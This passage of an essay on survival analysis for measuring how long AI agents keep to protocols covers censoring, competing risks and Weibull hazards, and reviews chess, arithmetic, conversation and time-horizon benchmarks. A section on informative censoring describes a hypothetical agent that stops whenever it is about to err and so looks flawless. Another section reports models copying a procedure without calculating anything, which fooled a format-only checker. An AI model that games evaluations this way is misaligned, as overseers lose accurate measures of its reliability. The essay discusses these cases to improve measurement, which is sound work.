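| Kaplan-Meier | 0.850 | 0.744 | 0.687 |

In the two-block model, the estimated hazard is 0.81% per step for the first 20 steps and 0.27% after that. This is weak evidence that the agent becomes less likely to break protocol as a run continues, because even with a constant hazard, three or more of the six violations would fall in the first 20 steps about 17% of the time. An analyst can also replace the blocks with a smooth curve, such as a Weibull hazard, which changes as a power of the step number.

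Regression's main advantage is that it can include other causes of risk. For the ledger, x could be the number of digits in the balance, the amount of text in the context, or whether constrained decoding was on, and it can change from step to step. Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio. When the hazard is a percent or less, this nearly equals the ratio of the two hazards, so an odds ratio of 2 means about twice the risk at each step.

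Using a single β assumes that the effect is the same at every step. Suppose agent D often starts in the wrong format but is reliable later, while agent E starts well but later loses count. Their hazards cross, which a model with a single β can't represent, so the estimate may show little difference between the agents. Estimating a separate β for early and late steps fixes this if there are enough violations.

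Predictors must also be known before the step whose outcome they predict. The total number of tokens in an episode doesn't qualify, because episodes that last longer have more tokens. Including it in a regression would make long contexts appear to protect the agent.

### How uncertain the curve is

The standard error of a Kaplan-Meier estimate comes from Greenwood's formula:

Var(S(t)) = S(t)² × Σ d / (r × (r − d)),

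where the sum runs over the steps with violations up to t, d is the number of violations at a step, and r is the number of episodes at risk there. At step 100 the sum is 0.0242, which gives a standard error of 0.107.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from 0.48 to 0.90. The entry *Kaplan–Meier Estimator* recommends calculating the interval on the log(−log S) scale instead, because this is more accurate in small samples and keeps the interval between 0 and 1. That method gives an interval from 0.43 to 0.85.

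The same limits give an interval for a horizon. The lower limit of the example's curve first falls below 50% at step 47, so the median could be as low as 47 steps. The upper limit never falls below 50%, so the data give no upper bound on the median. The interval for the 80% horizon is even less helpful, running from 5 steps to beyond 100.

These intervals are pointwise, so each one covers the true value at its own step 95% of the time, but the chance that all of them do so at once is lower. A claim about the whole curve requires a confidence band, which is wider. In the entry's example, on 138 patients with liver disease, the band uses a multiplier of 2.99 instead of 1.96.

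Estimates near the end of a curve can rest on very few episodes. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) suggests ending the plot before so few remain. This is usually less of a problem in agent studies than in medical ones, because most clean episodes run to the same step limit. In the example, 12 of the 20 episodes are still under observation at step 100.

### Repeated runs of the same ledger

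Greenwood's formula treats the 20 episodes as independent. If they were five runs on each of four ledgers, the formula would underestimate the variance, because runs on a hard ledger tend to fail together. If the ledger alone determined the outcome, the evaluator would have only four independent observations.

A rule of thumb from survey statistics is that the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per ledger and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two runs of the same ledger. For five runs and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3. The 20 episodes carry about as much information as seven independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.107 to about 0.185.

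In *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology*, Barenbrug, Godding and colleagues (2026) recommend two ways to analyze data from patients who share a clinic, and both also apply to runs that share a ledger. An evaluator can compute robust standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups, or fit a frailty model, which gives each group its own unobserved level of risk. A third option, convenient for computer experiments, is to resample whole ledgers at random many times and recompute the curve each time to see how much it varies. None of these methods works well with only four ledgers. An evaluator usually learns more about ledgers in general by running more of them once each than by running the same few repeatedly.

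### When episodes can fail in more than one way

In the example, two episodes ended with a format violation and four with a wrong balance. An operator may want the risk of each. The tempting method is to run Kaplan-Meier once per cause, treating the other cause as censoring. This gives the risk of a wrong balance in a world without format violations. The cumulative incidence function instead gives the share of episodes in which a wrong balance really is the first violation. It adds up, over the steps,

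S(t − 1) × (wrong balances at step t) / (episodes at risk at step t).

At step 80, for example, 74.4% of episodes are still clean, and one of the 13 episodes at risk gets its balance wrong, which adds 5.7 percentage points.

| First violation by step 100 | Cumulative incidence | One minus Kaplan-Meier for that cause |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Wrong balance | 21.3% | 23.5% |
| Sum | 31.3% | 33.5% |

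The cumulative incidences add up to exactly the share of episodes with any violation, 31.3%. The other column adds up to more than that. The gap grows when competing events are common. In a simulated example by Barenbrug and colleagues, patients stop taking a drug either because of side effects or because it doesn't work. Their ten-year risk of stopping because of side effects is 19% by cumulative incidence and 27% by Kaplan-Meier.

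If the club plans to switch on constrained decoding, which prevents nearly all format violations, the larger number, 23.5%, is the better forecast of wrong balances. This holds only if the episodes with format violations would otherwise have had wrong balances about as often as the rest, and if constrained decoding doesn't itself cause more arithmetic errors, as it did for some small models.

*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* warns of a related mistake. One minus the cumulative incidence of wrong balances is 78.7%, but this isn't the share of clean ledgers, because it also counts ledgers that failed on format first.

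This problem does not arise if the software repairs format violations and lets the episode continue, because the evaluator can then observe when the first wrong balance occurs.

### Agents that stop when they are confused

The Kaplan-Meier estimator is valid only if censoring is uninformative, meaning unrelated to the risk of a violation. This condition does not hold if an agent stops because it has lost track of the protocol.

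An agent that stopped every time it was about to make a mistake would have no violations. If the evaluator recorded those stops as censored, the agent's estimated survival would stay at 100% as long as any episode was still running, even if it never finished a ledger. A more persistent agent with the same bookkeeping ability would look much worse.

No statistical test can rule out dependence between censoring and failure from the episode table alone. Kaplan and Meier show that any set of observed times and endings fits both a model in which the two are independent and many models in which they aren't. The evaluator needs other information, such as the agent's last message before it stopped.

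A simple check is to calculate the best and worst cases. Suppose the episodes that ended at steps 20 and 60 in the example stopped because the agent gave up, not because of outages. If the agent would have broken the rules by step 100 in both, 60% of the 20 episodes would have been clean at that step, and if in neither, 70%. This 10-point range is narrow enough to be acceptable, but it would have been 40 percentage points wide if eight episodes had stopped early instead of two.

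Weighting can remove some of the bias. *Informative Censoring*, a paper on hospital data from the COVID-19 pandemic, explains the idea with 100 patients, of whom 80 go home before day 30. Each of the 20 who remain counts five times, to stand in for those who left. In practice, the weights depend on each patient's characteristics. Similarly, if the agent gave up on half of the ledgers with long numbers, each remaining ledger with long numbers would count twice. But weighting corrects only for recorded differences, so the bias remains if the agent gives up on ledgers that confuse it and the log contains no measure of confusion.

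Unlike doctors, evaluators of agents can restore the context as it stood at step 20 and require the agent to write record 21. The resulting record isn't quite what the agent would have written unprompted, but it shows whether the agent could still report the correct balance.

Deciding in advance to treat early stopping as an outcome is often simpler. If the protocol requires a record for every transaction, stopping early is a violation. If the protocol lets the agent hand over to a person, stopping to do so is a competing event, and the evaluator can report the shares of runs that are clean, violated and handed over at step 100.

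### A full application: 84,540 runs of a waiting game

Bogdanov and colleagues applied most of these methods to agents on a large scale. Their event is the decision to claim a reward early, rather than a format error, and the rules of their task explicitly allow early claims.

The task imitates the Stanford marshmallow test, in which a child could eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, the agent had to reply with one of two fixed sentences, saying either that it would wait or that it would eat the marshmallow. Eating earned one point and ended the episode, while waiting to the end earned two. The agents ran on eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 8B, all much weaker than today's best models.

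The prompts varied in four ways, giving 64 conditions for each model. The agent was either alone or able to see what other agents did. It played a child, an adult, a senior or nobody in particular. The prompt said the agent craved marshmallows, liked them or felt neutral about them, or didn't mention its desire for them. A tool for asking itself questions was either optional or compulsory.

Agents claimed early in 14,025 runs (16.6%). The paper gives 17.6%, probably because it averages over conditions with unequal numbers of runs. In 6.2% of runs, the agent claimed at the first opportunity.

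The hazard regression had a separate baseline for each step, as well as terms for the model and the four factors:

| Comparison | Odds ratio for claiming at a given step |
|---|---|
| Child instead of adult | 8.65 |
| Senior instead of adult | 5.60 |
| No stated desire instead of a craving | 0.24 |
| Compulsory instead of optional self-questioning | 1.10 |
| Alone instead of in company | 0.99 |

The hazards had three broad shapes. The risk stayed low and nearly flat for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had an early spike, with most of its risk in the first two or three steps. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise near the end. The grouping is loose, and the paper lists Qwen3-235B as nearly flat in one place and as early-spike in another.

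The shapes of the hazard curves also depended on the prompt. When Bogdanov and colleagues removed the personas, the early spike shrank and the hazard flattened. A hazard curve therefore describes a model together with its instructions, so an evaluator who changes the ledger prompt will probably need to measure it again.

Some of the paper's summary figures are hard to reconcile. It reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. With a limit of 20 steps, the 82.45% of runs that waited to the end would alone contribute 16.49, so the calculation probably ran to step 19, the last step when numbering starts at zero. If so, the agents that claimed did so after fewer than five steps on average. The paper also reports a median of about 17 steps for those agents, which can't be right if the average is below five. The 17 may be an average of medians across conditions.

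The small p-values also call for some caution, because Bogdanov and colleagues don't mention correcting for clustering, even though many runs share the same prompt and agents that run together could react to each other. An odds ratio of 8.65 would easily remain significant with wider standard errors, but one of 1.10 might not.

All but 15 of the 84,540 runs ended in a valid action. The paper mentions this figure only as a check on data quality, though it may be the most relevant one for rigid protocols. The rate is impressive for older models, but the format was about as easy as possible, and the software converted some irregular answers into permitted ones before counting.

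### A second application: holding on to a correct answer

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, took a similar approach to conversations in which a user tries to talk a model out of a correct answer. They put 700 questions to nine models, kept the conversations in which the first answer was right, and followed up with up to eight challenges, such as misleading hints or appeals to expert opinion. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that stayed correct through the eighth challenge. The data cover 36,951 turns.

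They found that a sudden change of content from one prompt to the next raised the hazard. A larger total change so far appeared to lower it, which they interpret as a sign that the models adapt. Part of this apparent decrease may be an artifact like the one described above for token counts. Some of their regressions summarize the drift over a whole conversation, and if the total stops at the first wrong answer, longer conversations will have larger totals whatever effect drift has.

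Their checks also showed that the effects of drift changed over the course of a conversation, so a statistical model with one constant effect fitted poorly. Their standard errors allowed for correlation between turns of the same conversation, but all nine language models answered the same questions, so a question on which every model is easy to sway counts up to nine times. The same happens with a hard ledger when several agents attempt it.

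## How long agents have kept to rules in games, procedures and conversations

Benchmarks based on games, arithmetic and long conversations come closer to timing when an agent breaks a protocol than the marshmallow study, which timed a decision, or the persuasion study, which timed a change of answer. Most of these benchmarks report average accuracy or final results, but several give enough detail to estimate how long the agents kept to the rules.

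### Chess with three permitted actions

In *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), more than 50 models played chess under a small, fully formal protocol. The model may ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move, and a program checks every action. Moves must be in UCI notation, which gives the starting and finishing squares, as in `e7e5`. For each move, the model has up to ten turns of conversation, with up to three attempts per turn to produce a valid action. If it runs out of either, it loses the game. The game is a draw if it reaches 100 moves by each side.

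Each model played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. Rule failures ended 71.9% of games for the 29 non-reasoning models and 24.4% for the 15 reasoning models. These averages leave out more than ten models that scored zero, often because they had trouble following the instructions.

The percentages also don't account for game length. Reasoning models made about 47 moves of their own per game and non-reasoning models about 37. Reasoning models therefore had one failed game per 190 moves and non-reasoning models one per 51, so the gap per move is wider than the gap per game.

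Game length matters even more for models with no rule failures, such as o3 and Qwen2.5-Max. OpenAI's o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 of its games in about 20 moves each. Qwen2.5-Max, a non-reasoning model, won none, and its games nearly always ran to the limit. By the rule of three from the discussion of benchmark sizes, o3's 600 or so moves are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.5% per move, and Qwen2.5-Max's 2,960 with a rate of up to about 0.1%, so the evidence of keeping to the rules is stronger for Qwen2.5-Max even though it played worse.

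The project's public page, *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, reports Game Duration, the share of the maximum game length that a model completes before a rule failure. This is close to a restricted mean survival time divided by the length limit, but it has two drawbacks. A score of 100% means no rule failure interrupted any game, so a quick win apparently counts as a full-length run. The measure also gives the same 50% to a model that always fails halfway and to one that fails on its first move in half its games and never fails in the others.

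LLM Chess starts a new conversation for every move and leaves out the game's history, so a game is a series of short tasks on changing positions. The benchmark therefore can't show how a long context affects an agent, and self-conditioning can't occur because the model's earlier mistakes are not in its context.

### Illegal moves and the games they cost

A model that makes many illegal moves may lose very few games because of them, depending on how many retries the software allows. Suppose an agent's proposals are illegal 20% of the time, independently of each other, and it has to make 40 moves:

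| Attempts allowed per move | Chance of running out on one move | Chance of losing the game this way |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 99.99% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27% |
| 11 | 0.000002% | under one in a million |

*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models up to early 2025, including o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on chess, Connect Four and other games. The prompt lists the legal moves, and the model may retry up to ten times after an illegal one before it automatically loses. The last row of the table corresponds to this rule. In the competitive board games, Yao and colleagues measure match results and how often the model picks one of a solver's best moves, so a model that proposed an illegal move on every other turn and then corrected itself could score as well as one that proposed only legal moves. Real models will lose more games than the table suggests if they tend to repeat the same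 illegal move.

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese chess endgames, reports both quantities for newer models. It gave 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, 119 positions in which the side to move can force checkmate. Each model tried each position three times, with at most 20 moves of its own per attempt. A model lost the game if it made more than three illegal moves in a row.

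In one setting, the software showed the board and the legal moves after every move, and 2.7% of attempts ended in a loss for invalid actions or for giving no command. In the other, it showed the board only once, so the model had to work out the position from the moves played, and the share of attempts lost this way rose to 27.6%.

In the second setting, the software rejected 5% to 9% of the actions of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These models recovered from at least 88% of the rejections, so few rejections led to a forfeit. The software rejected 93% of Mistral Large 3's actions, and the model recovered from fewer than 5% of those rejections. A per-action error rate and a count of forfeits would both rank Mistral last, but only the error rate would show that the best models also lose track of the board fairly often.

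The missing board may account for less of the rise in forfeits than it seems to, because the second setting also used a different prompt and gave less feedback. When Chai and colleagues reran the two strongest models with the original prompt but without the board updates or the extra commands, most of the drop in wins disappeared. They report this check only for wins, not for illegal moves.

### Procedures of 5 to 95 steps

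The published task most similar to the ledger is an arithmetic one in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026). Panda, Kadasi and colleagues gave two numbers and a written procedure of 5 to 95 steps to 15 open models, which ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to about a trillion (Kimi K2.5). Each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides earlier results. The models had to show every step and put the final value between two answer tags. An ordinary program computed the correct values.

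On average, models' first answers were right for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Panda and colleagues also located the first wrong step for ten models that usually showed their work. The share of steps before that error fell from 88.8% in the shortest procedures to 28.4% in the longest.

Most of the drop from 88.8% to 28.4% follows from the way the measure works, and it isn't evidence that later steps are riskier. The average number of steps completed before the first error grew from 4.4 to 27. An agent with a constant 3.5% risk of error at each step would on average complete 90% of a 5-step procedure and 28% of a 95-step one before its first error, almost exactly as observed. The same risk predicts that 27% of outputs, averaged over all ten lengths, would have no wrong step, and the ten models averaged about 29%. This agreement doesn't establish that any one model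 has a constant risk, because the averages mix models and tasks with very different risks.

The study also shows that checking only the form of an output can be badly misleading. A simple script counted the step labels in each output and classed it as exact execution if the number of labels matched the number of steps in the procedure. Only 36.9% of the 433,818 outputs in this class had every step correct, and 8.8% contained values for fewer than half of the steps, often because the model had copied out the procedure without calculating anything.

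Checking only the final answer also misses errors. For seven of the ten models, 12% to 20% of examples had a correct answer despite a wrong intermediate step.

Panda and colleagues' checker accepted a step if it was within 0.1% of the correct result. When they loosened the tolerance to 1%, the average share of steps that Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model, completed before its first error rose from 51.7% to 85.1%. Most of its early errors were therefore small approximations, which would still be unacceptable in a ledger that has to balance to the penny.

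Format failures also became more common as the procedures got longer. The share of outputs with a readable answer fell by about 25 percentage points between the shortest and longest procedures, and missing answers made up 43% of wrong answers at 95 steps. The prompt may have contributed, because it asked the models to show every step but also said the output must contain only the tagged answer. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that this is ambiguous.

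Longer procedures can also produce larger numbers, but this explains only part of the decline, because accuracy still fell from 59.6% in the shortest procedures to 33.6% in the longest when every value stayed below 100. The largest models did much better than the rest on the tasks that allow a direct comparison, which had small inputs and required little looking back. DeepSeek-V3.2 got every step right in 99.3% of these outputs, compared with 31% to 67% for the ten models above.

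### Fifty turns, with a model as judge

Conversation benchmarks run long enough for survival analysis, but many of their rules are too loose for a program to check. For *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,446 instructions from real chats, such as giving only snarky replies or avoiding all pronouns. They built 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each and tested ten open models and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. A language model, gpt-oss-120b, judged whether each reply followed the rules in force.

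Average accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by 26% with a single rule given at the start, by 38% with three rules given together, and by 63% with three rules introduced one after another. Gemini did best, but its accuracy still fell by up to 12% with one rule and by 40% when rules accumulated.

When a new rule replaced the old one every ten turns, accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. The length of the conversation alone therefore can't explain the decline. The distance from the latest instruction seems to matter more, although accuracy fell faster after each replacement than it had at the start. Restating a protocol's rules periodically might also help, but Canaverde and colleagues tested only new rules.

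The judge is accurate enough for these averages but not for a survival curve. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on replies that other models had written either to follow a rule or to break it. It missed only 0.7% of the violations but wrongly rejected 11.5% of the replies meant to comply. If those false alarms occurred at random, only 0.2% of a perfect agent's 50-turn conversations would pass. In practice, the mistakes probably cluster on certain rules, so more conversations would pass. False alarms distort per-turn accuracy much less, because a steady rate of them lowers accuracy at every turn without creating a downward trend.

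Some of the rules are formal, such as replying in capital letters or in at most 100 words, and a program could check them. Rescoring only the conversations with such rules by program would give a survival curve without errors from a model judge.

### Stories that end at the first contradiction

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents a conversation benchmark that does plot survival directly. It uses 100 interactive stories made from film synopses. The tested model narrates, and another model plays a character who tries to rush the story or get around its rules. Each story starts with a list of facts and a list of commitments, such as one event having to come before another. After each reply, an auditor (Gemini 2.5 Flash) checks for contradictions, broken commitments and player actions that the narrator ignored. The story ends at the first confirmed conflict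 or after 100 turns.

GPT-5.2 lasted longest of the six models, with 42% of its stories free of conflicts after 20 turns. Its runs averaged 33 turns, compared with 16 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and fewer than three for Kimi K2.5. Across all models, 3.5% of stories reached turn 100 without a conflict.

GPT-5.2 kept 42% of stories clean through turn 20, and those stories then failed at a lower rate than stories had in the first 20 turns. At a constant failure rate, stories would have stayed clean for an average of 23 turns, ten fewer than observed. Perhaps some stories are easier to keep consistent than others.

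The amount of work per turn also varies here. GPT-5.2 survived twice as long as DeepSeek-V3.2 but got through less of the plot, 9.9% against 15.4%. A narrator can put off a contradiction by letting very little happen, whereas a ledger agent has to produce one record per transaction. When the work per step can vary this much, it is useful to also measure survival per unit of progress.

The player's behavior also made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini averaged 22 turns against the disruptive player and 46 with a cooperative one. A memory system that summarizes earlier events raised its average against the disruptive player to 30 turns. With this system, it broke commitments in 4% of stories instead of 26%, but ignored the player's actions in 38% instead of 13%. The summaries may have left out details of what the player had just done.

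A model makes the judgments, but the evidence on their quality is better than for SEQUOR. Human experts reviewed 100 results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed four. But the choice of auditor affects the tail of the curve. With GPT-5.2 as the auditor, none of GPT-4o-mini's stories reached the turn limit or a successful ending, while five did under each of two other auditors. Ma and colleagues also count ignoring the player as a conflict, so the curve mixes failures of consistency with failures of responsiveness.

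### Do prohibitions fade while requirements last?

A rule can require something, such as a header on every reply, or forbid something, such as bullet points. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) argues that models stop following prohibitions as the context grows but keep meeting requirements. If that holds generally, an operator who monitors only the required elements would miss these failures.

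The experiment had 4,416 trials on 12 models. In each trial, the agent investigated a simulated software fault. At turn 2 it read a policy with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about formatting. At a set turn between 5 and 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and Gamage used simple text patterns to score that reply for compliance. Every combination of model, condition and turn had about 30 trials.

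The best-known result is a fall in compliance with prohibitions from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, while compliance with requirements stayed at 100%. These figures come from one model, Mistral Large 3, and compare one prohibition with one requirement. Here are all eight rules for that model, in the condition without added tool descriptions:

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
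| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Begin with a status header | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headings | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| Never use the word "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |

Compliance fell sharply for two prohibitions and slightly for one, and it held for two. Results for individual rules in three other models are mixed. In the same condition, Qwen 3.5 also used more bullet points over time, but it left out the required audit tag in more than half of its replies at every depth. Nemotron 120B improved on all three requirements between turns 5 and 25. Gemma 4 31B kept every rule almost perfectly. There is good evidence that some models follow a ban on bullet points less over time, but much weaker evidence that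 this happens with prohibitions in general.

Gamage favors the explanation that accumulating text draws the model's attention away from the policy. In one condition, 20 extra tool descriptions added about 10,000 tokens, and in another, neutral descriptions of similar length replaced them. The neutral descriptions had little or no effect on one model and a modest effect on another. Neither model is among the four with results for individual rules, so we can't use the comparison to explain why Mistral's bullet points came back.

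The model may also be copying its earlier replies. Each of them contains the required header, which gives the model an example to imitate, but obeying a prohibition provides no such example. Once the model uses a bullet point, that becomes an example too, which is self-conditioning again. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't separate copying from fading attention and suggests testing models on an artificial history without violations. Longer replies are another possible cause. By turn 25 the agent has more findings to report, and a longer report has more places for a bullet point. Gamage did not adjust for length.

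A later preregistered study of DeepSeek V4 Pro ran 9,000 sessions on prohibitions and 1,800 on a requirement, and found the opposite gap. At depth 10, the model respected the prohibitions in 39% of sessions and met the requirement in 0%.

The two experiments differ in at least four ways:

- Gamage's headline result is for Mistral Large 3, and the later study tested only DeepSeek V4 Pro.
- Gamage used ordinary formatting rules. The later study's main rules were bracketed commands in capitals, such as RESOLVE, AWAIT and FATAL.
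- In Gamage's trials, the turns between the policy and the test contained the agent's own work. The later study put in prepared conversational filler, some of which turned out to repeat the wording of the rules and so acted as a reminder.
- Text patterns gave all of Gamage's verdicts, while the later study also used a model as a judge.

The filler may be the most important difference. If it contained no replies with the required element, DeepSeek had no earlier examples to copy, and requirements would lose the advantage they had in Gamage's trials. This would explain the 0%, but the studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference reversed the gap. The later study still shows that requirements don't always outlast prohibitions.

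It also found that every violation of the bracketed commands was "knowing", meaning the model broke a rule it still knew. Kruthof (2026) found similar behavior in 2,146 runs in which seven models refined research ideas over several turns. The models accurately restated constraints while breaking them, at rates from 8% to 99% depending on the model. Asking an agent to repeat its rules is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow them.

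Most of the ledger's rules are requirements, and every correct record is an example for the next. One rule instead prohibits extra text after the record, and agent C broke it at step 100 by adding a polite remark. An evaluator could test the dispute by writing that rule in two ways, as "end with the closing brace" and as "add nothing after the record". If she used the same history of correct records with both versions, a difference in how long agents kept the rule could come only from the wording.

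### Which data could give a survival curve

Only Ma and colleagues published a survival curve. The other studies differ in how much work it would take to make one:

| Study | Who judges | Longest run | What the data could give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | program | 100 moves | time to a forfeit, from the released games, with checkmate as a competing event |
| Yao and colleagues | program | a full game | time to the first illegal move, if the logs keep the retries |
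| Chai and colleagues | program | 20 moves | time to the first rejected move, for models from 2026 |
| Panda and colleagues | program | 95 steps | time to the first wrong step, separately for each procedure length |
| Canaverde and colleagues | model | 50 turns | a usable curve only for rules that a program can rescore |
| Ma and colleagues | model | 100 turns | the published curve, by turn |
| Gamage | program | 25 turns | time to the first broken rule, for the four models with results for each rule |

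Gamage's trials need the least extra work because the released records include a judgment of whether each reply from turn 3 onward followed each rule. The published compliance rates cover only the detailed report in each trial, so they can't replace these records.

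## Whether the risk of a violation rises or falls during a run

A survival curve declines whether the risk of a violation at each step rises, stays constant or falls during a run; only the shape of the decline differs. Operators need to know which case applies. If the risk rises, splitting a long ledger among several fresh agents may help, but if it falls, each fresh agent starts again at the riskiest steps.

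With a constant hazard, survival follows the exponential formula

S(t) = exp(−λt),

where λ is the risk per step. For small risks this is nearly the same as p^t. An agent with a constant hazard has a half-life of ln(2)/λ steps, in which half of its clean episodes have a first violation, however long they have already run.

The Weibull formula adds a shape parameter, k, which lets the hazard change:

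S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), with hazard h(t) = (k/s) × (t/s)^(k−1).

The scale s stretches or shrinks the curve along the step axis. When k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to the exponential one. The hazard falls during the run if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the step number multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1), so the hazard drops by about a quarter if k is 0.6 and doubles if k is 2.

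Here are three agents with the same 50% horizon of 100 steps:

| Shape k | Hazard | S(10) | S(50) | S(100) | S(200) | S(400) | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falling | 84% | 63% | 50% | 35% | 20% | under 1 step |
| 1 | constant | 93% | 71% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 1 step |
| 2 | rising | 99% | 84% | 50% | 6% | 0.002% | 12 steps |

An agent whose hazard falls during a run can still do worse than others on short ledgers. The agent with k = 0.6 is the best of the three on 400-record ledgers but the worst on 10-record ones.

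### Half-lives and time horizons

The best-known dispute about hazard shapes concerns METR's data on software tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, an agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it is predicted to complete half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. Each agent attempts each task several times and either passes or fails. METR then fits the curve

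P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls.

These data differ from a protocol log in two ways. First, the time a human needs for a task measures its difficulty, not how long the agent runs or how many steps it takes. METR notes that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because the work splits into independent pieces. A ledger of 1,000 routine records might not count as very long either. Second, the curve uses only the final result of each attempt, so it doesn't show when a failed attempt went wrong or whether a successful one included errors that the agent repaired.

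Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant risk of failure for every minute a task would take a human. An agent that completes day-long tasks half the time would complete two-day tasks a quarter of the time, and its 80% horizon should be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model then in the data, it was 25% (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. By eye, the exponential curve fitted about as well as METR's, with one parameter instead of two.

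The people who attempted the tasks did not fit this pattern. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate at 12 hours would be only 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25% because it halves the success rate each time the task length doubles, instead of squaring it.) Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the curve may combine people of different ability.

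Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to the same kind of data. The shape parameter was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton took this to suggest that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but warned that the effects of a task's length and difficulty are hard to tell apart in this data. The Weibull curve fitted no better overall than METR's, with each fitting better for seven models.

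Ord changed his view within weeks, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". He was persuaded because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1, which indicates a declining hazard rate. The fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. But all of the models had attempted the same tasks, so a feature of those tasks could have lowered every shape estimate.

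The choice of curve matters most where high reliability is required. According to Ord, the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of what METR's curve predicts, and the data don't favor either curve. METR (2026) wrote in a January note on the limits of time horizons that the current tasks can't support a 99% horizon, and that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths. In a second note, from March, METR (2026) compared a dozen ways of drawing the curve and found that the Weibull and several logistic versions predicted results on unseen families of tasks about equally well.

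### How a mixture creates a false decline

Suppose that half of an agent's episodes have a hazard of 10% at every step and the other half have a hazard of 1%. As with the easy and hard ledgers earlier, no episode's risk changes, but those still running are increasingly the safe ones:

| Clean steps so far | Risky episodes, as a share of those still clean | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
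| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 1.1% |

If some tasks are harder than others per minute, the combined survival curve will show a falling hazard even when every task has a constant one, as Ord warned in a footnote to his first paper. A Weibull curve drawn through the pooled survival rates at steps 10 and 50 has a shape of 0.58, close to the 0.6 that Ord gives as typical of AI agents. A shape below 1 means a falling hazard, but the pooled figures alone can't show whether the agent's risk of a violation falls within individual tasks.

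METR's tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take a human 1.5 to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

The time humans take on a task is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of 228 tasks was for 26 AI systems. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose steadily with the logarithm of human time outside that range. This flat stretch comes from comparing different tasks, so it is not evidence about what happens during any one run, although reading the curve as a survival curve would make the hazard appear to dip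 between minute 2 and minute 30.

METR's March note describes two further problems that flatten the curve, which makes the hazard appear to fall faster. First, agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the fitted curve became much steeper. Second, the human times are noisy. About a fifth of individual timed attempts differ from the estimated true value by more than a factor of three, which blurs the difference between short and long tasks.

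Protocol studies can avoid the problems of measuring length in human time by counting steps instead. But pooling results from easy and hard ledgers, or from several agents, still creates a false decline in the measured risk of a violation.

### A projection from unlike agents

Mixing probably explains some strange figures in Mittal's study of step count and context. Mittal uses a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 to project how often agents would succeed on tasks as long as those in well-known benchmarks. The projection for eight steps is 42%, but if every step succeeded 61% of the time, an agent would complete all eight only 2% of the time.

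| Steps | 0.61^t | Mittal's projection | Two groups | Three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2% | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| 15 | 0.06% | 36% | 43% | 36% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 33% | 41% | 33% |
| 30 | under 0.001% | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | 24% | 18% | 24% |

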